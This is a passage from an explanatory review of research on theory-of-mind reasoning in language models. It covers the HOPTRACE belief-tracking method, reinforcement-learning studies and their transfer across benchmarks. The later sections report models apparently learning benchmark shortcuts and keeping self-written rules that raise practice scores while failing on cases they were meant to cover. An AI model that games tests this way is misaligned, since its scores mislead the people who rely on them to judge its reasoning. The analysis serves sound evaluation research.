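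These errors should cluster in the scenes the model misread, as they did for the hypothetical Model A. This clustering would narrow the gap between single-question and all-correct scores even if the model were no better at reading scenes. The reminder that helped models predict Mary's behaviour has a similar weakness, because it carries an earlier answer forward whether or not it is correct.

Most of HOPTRACE's remaining errors seem to come from the records. On the 90 questions about the original versions of HOPTOM's ten plots, it scored 73.1% with records written by models and 100% with correct ones. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers planned who sees what before writing the stories, and checked the certified answers using the same rules that the program follows. But it shows that the program didn't cause the 27-point loss with model-written records.

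Weaker models benefited less because their records were worse. HOPTRACE raised Gemma 4 31B's score across all of HOPTOM's questions from 33.2% to 67.7%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 25.3% to 38.7%. Qwen3's records often left out who knew that someone else was watching.

You and colleagues tested three simpler versions of the method:

| Change to HOPTRACE | Average loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Record who saw each event, but not who knew that they saw it | 23.5 points |
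| Step back through each person's own beliefs instead of searching for the full chain | 39.9 points |
| Have the language model apply the rules instead of the program | 20.4 points |

The last change lowered accuracy only slightly for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it cut DeepSeek's to 29.2% and Gemini's to 34.4%. So some models can write a usable record but fail to follow it.

Zheng and colleagues found something similar on FANToM. When they gave CogRSI the correct list of people who heard each line, its accuracy on belief questions rose from 79.3% to 91.2%, but its All* score barely changed, going from 26.0% to 25.2%. The model still had to turn the record into separate lists, yes/no answers and descriptions of beliefs, and it kept making mistakes on some of them.

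A program could produce the lists and yes/no answers directly from a shared record, so they would always agree. HOPTRACE was not built for this, and You and colleagues did not test it on FANToM. HOPTRACE must also be told in advance what the beliefs are about, such as the location of a key, and it can't represent someone who is unsure or who draws a conclusion from indirect clues.

### Training on theory-of-mind questions

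Training can produce very high scores on the kind of question a model practises. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right layout. Training made higher-scoring responses more likely.

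They trained versions of the model on 900 questions from each of one, two or three benchmarks. From FANToM, they used two-choice belief questions and some factual ones, and kept the list questions for testing. All scores below are single-question accuracy.

| | FANToM, two-choice | FANToM, lists | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, before training | 27.0 | 43.0 | 59.2 |
| Trained on FANToM | 91.5 | 40.9 | 59.9 |
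| Trained on FANToM, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 92.0 | 41.8 | 59.4 |

After training on FANToM, the model was nearly always right about what Kailey believes, but its accuracy on "who can answer?" lists, such as the list of who knew the breed, fell from 48.0% to 38.3%. Even with perfect answers to everything else, it could therefore have passed only about 38% of sets.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about transfer. They trained five Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order and on stories from ExploreToM. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 17.8% to 94.5% on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on, and from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi.

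The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. ToMi and Hi-ToM both use formulaic stories about objects that move between containers, so a method learned on one may work on the other. FANToM's lists require a different kind of answer, and OpenToM includes questions such as how full a container seems to a character. Sarangi and Salam also saw scores on unpractised fourth-order Hi-ToM questions rise from 34.2% to 94.2%.

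Neither study reports how often models answered every question about a scene correctly, and both rewarded models for one answer at a time. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on one question type while contradicting itself on another. Rewarding it only when all its answers about a scene are right would target this failure directly, though a small model might at first get that reward too rarely to learn from it.

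### Do better scores come with better reasoning?

Lu and colleagues' smaller models scored higher, but their reasoning nearly disappeared. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often repeated the answer instead of giving their reasoning.

The larger models continued to write out who had seen what. Lu and colleagues gave the best one's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, which then got 91.8% of fourth-order questions right instead of 30.5%. When they removed the final sentence of the reasoning, it still got 77.3% right. This suggests the reasoning was useful, although earlier sentences may also have given away some answers.

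Models did not need written reasoning to score well, however. The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on correct answers without any reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.3% on Hi-ToM after this training and 83.3% after reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning also cut scores on a set of school mathematics problems to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning left them about the same.

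A model could learn shortcuts for some benchmark questions. According to *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), naming the last container mentioned applies to 42% of ExploreToM questions and is right for 72% of those. In FANToM's two-choice factual questions, an option containing the words "does not provide" is always wrong.

Sarangi and Salam suspect that their model learned patterns of this kind. After training on the first three orders of Hi-ToM, its score rose with each order, from 73.3% on first-order questions to 94.2% on fourth-order ones. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut its first-order score from 65.8% to 35.0%. A model that had learned to track who saw what should not have become so much worse at the simplest belief questions. The higher scores on deeper questions don't prove a shortcut, because the answers to those questions often don't depend on the answers to simpler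 ones.

Zheng and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning more directly. They had a language model study its own mistakes and write rules to replace CogRSI's expert-written one. The system kept rules that raised accuracy on practice questions. The researchers then had two other models translate each rule into code, and ran the code on thousands of tiny scenes with known answers. Of the 330 rules they could judge, 286 gave a wrong answer in at least one situation they were meant to cover.

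Many of these rules still helped in practice. Under one, if Ben was in the room when something happened, Amy will assume he knows about it. That is usually right, and the practice stories never included anyone who was in the room but asleep.
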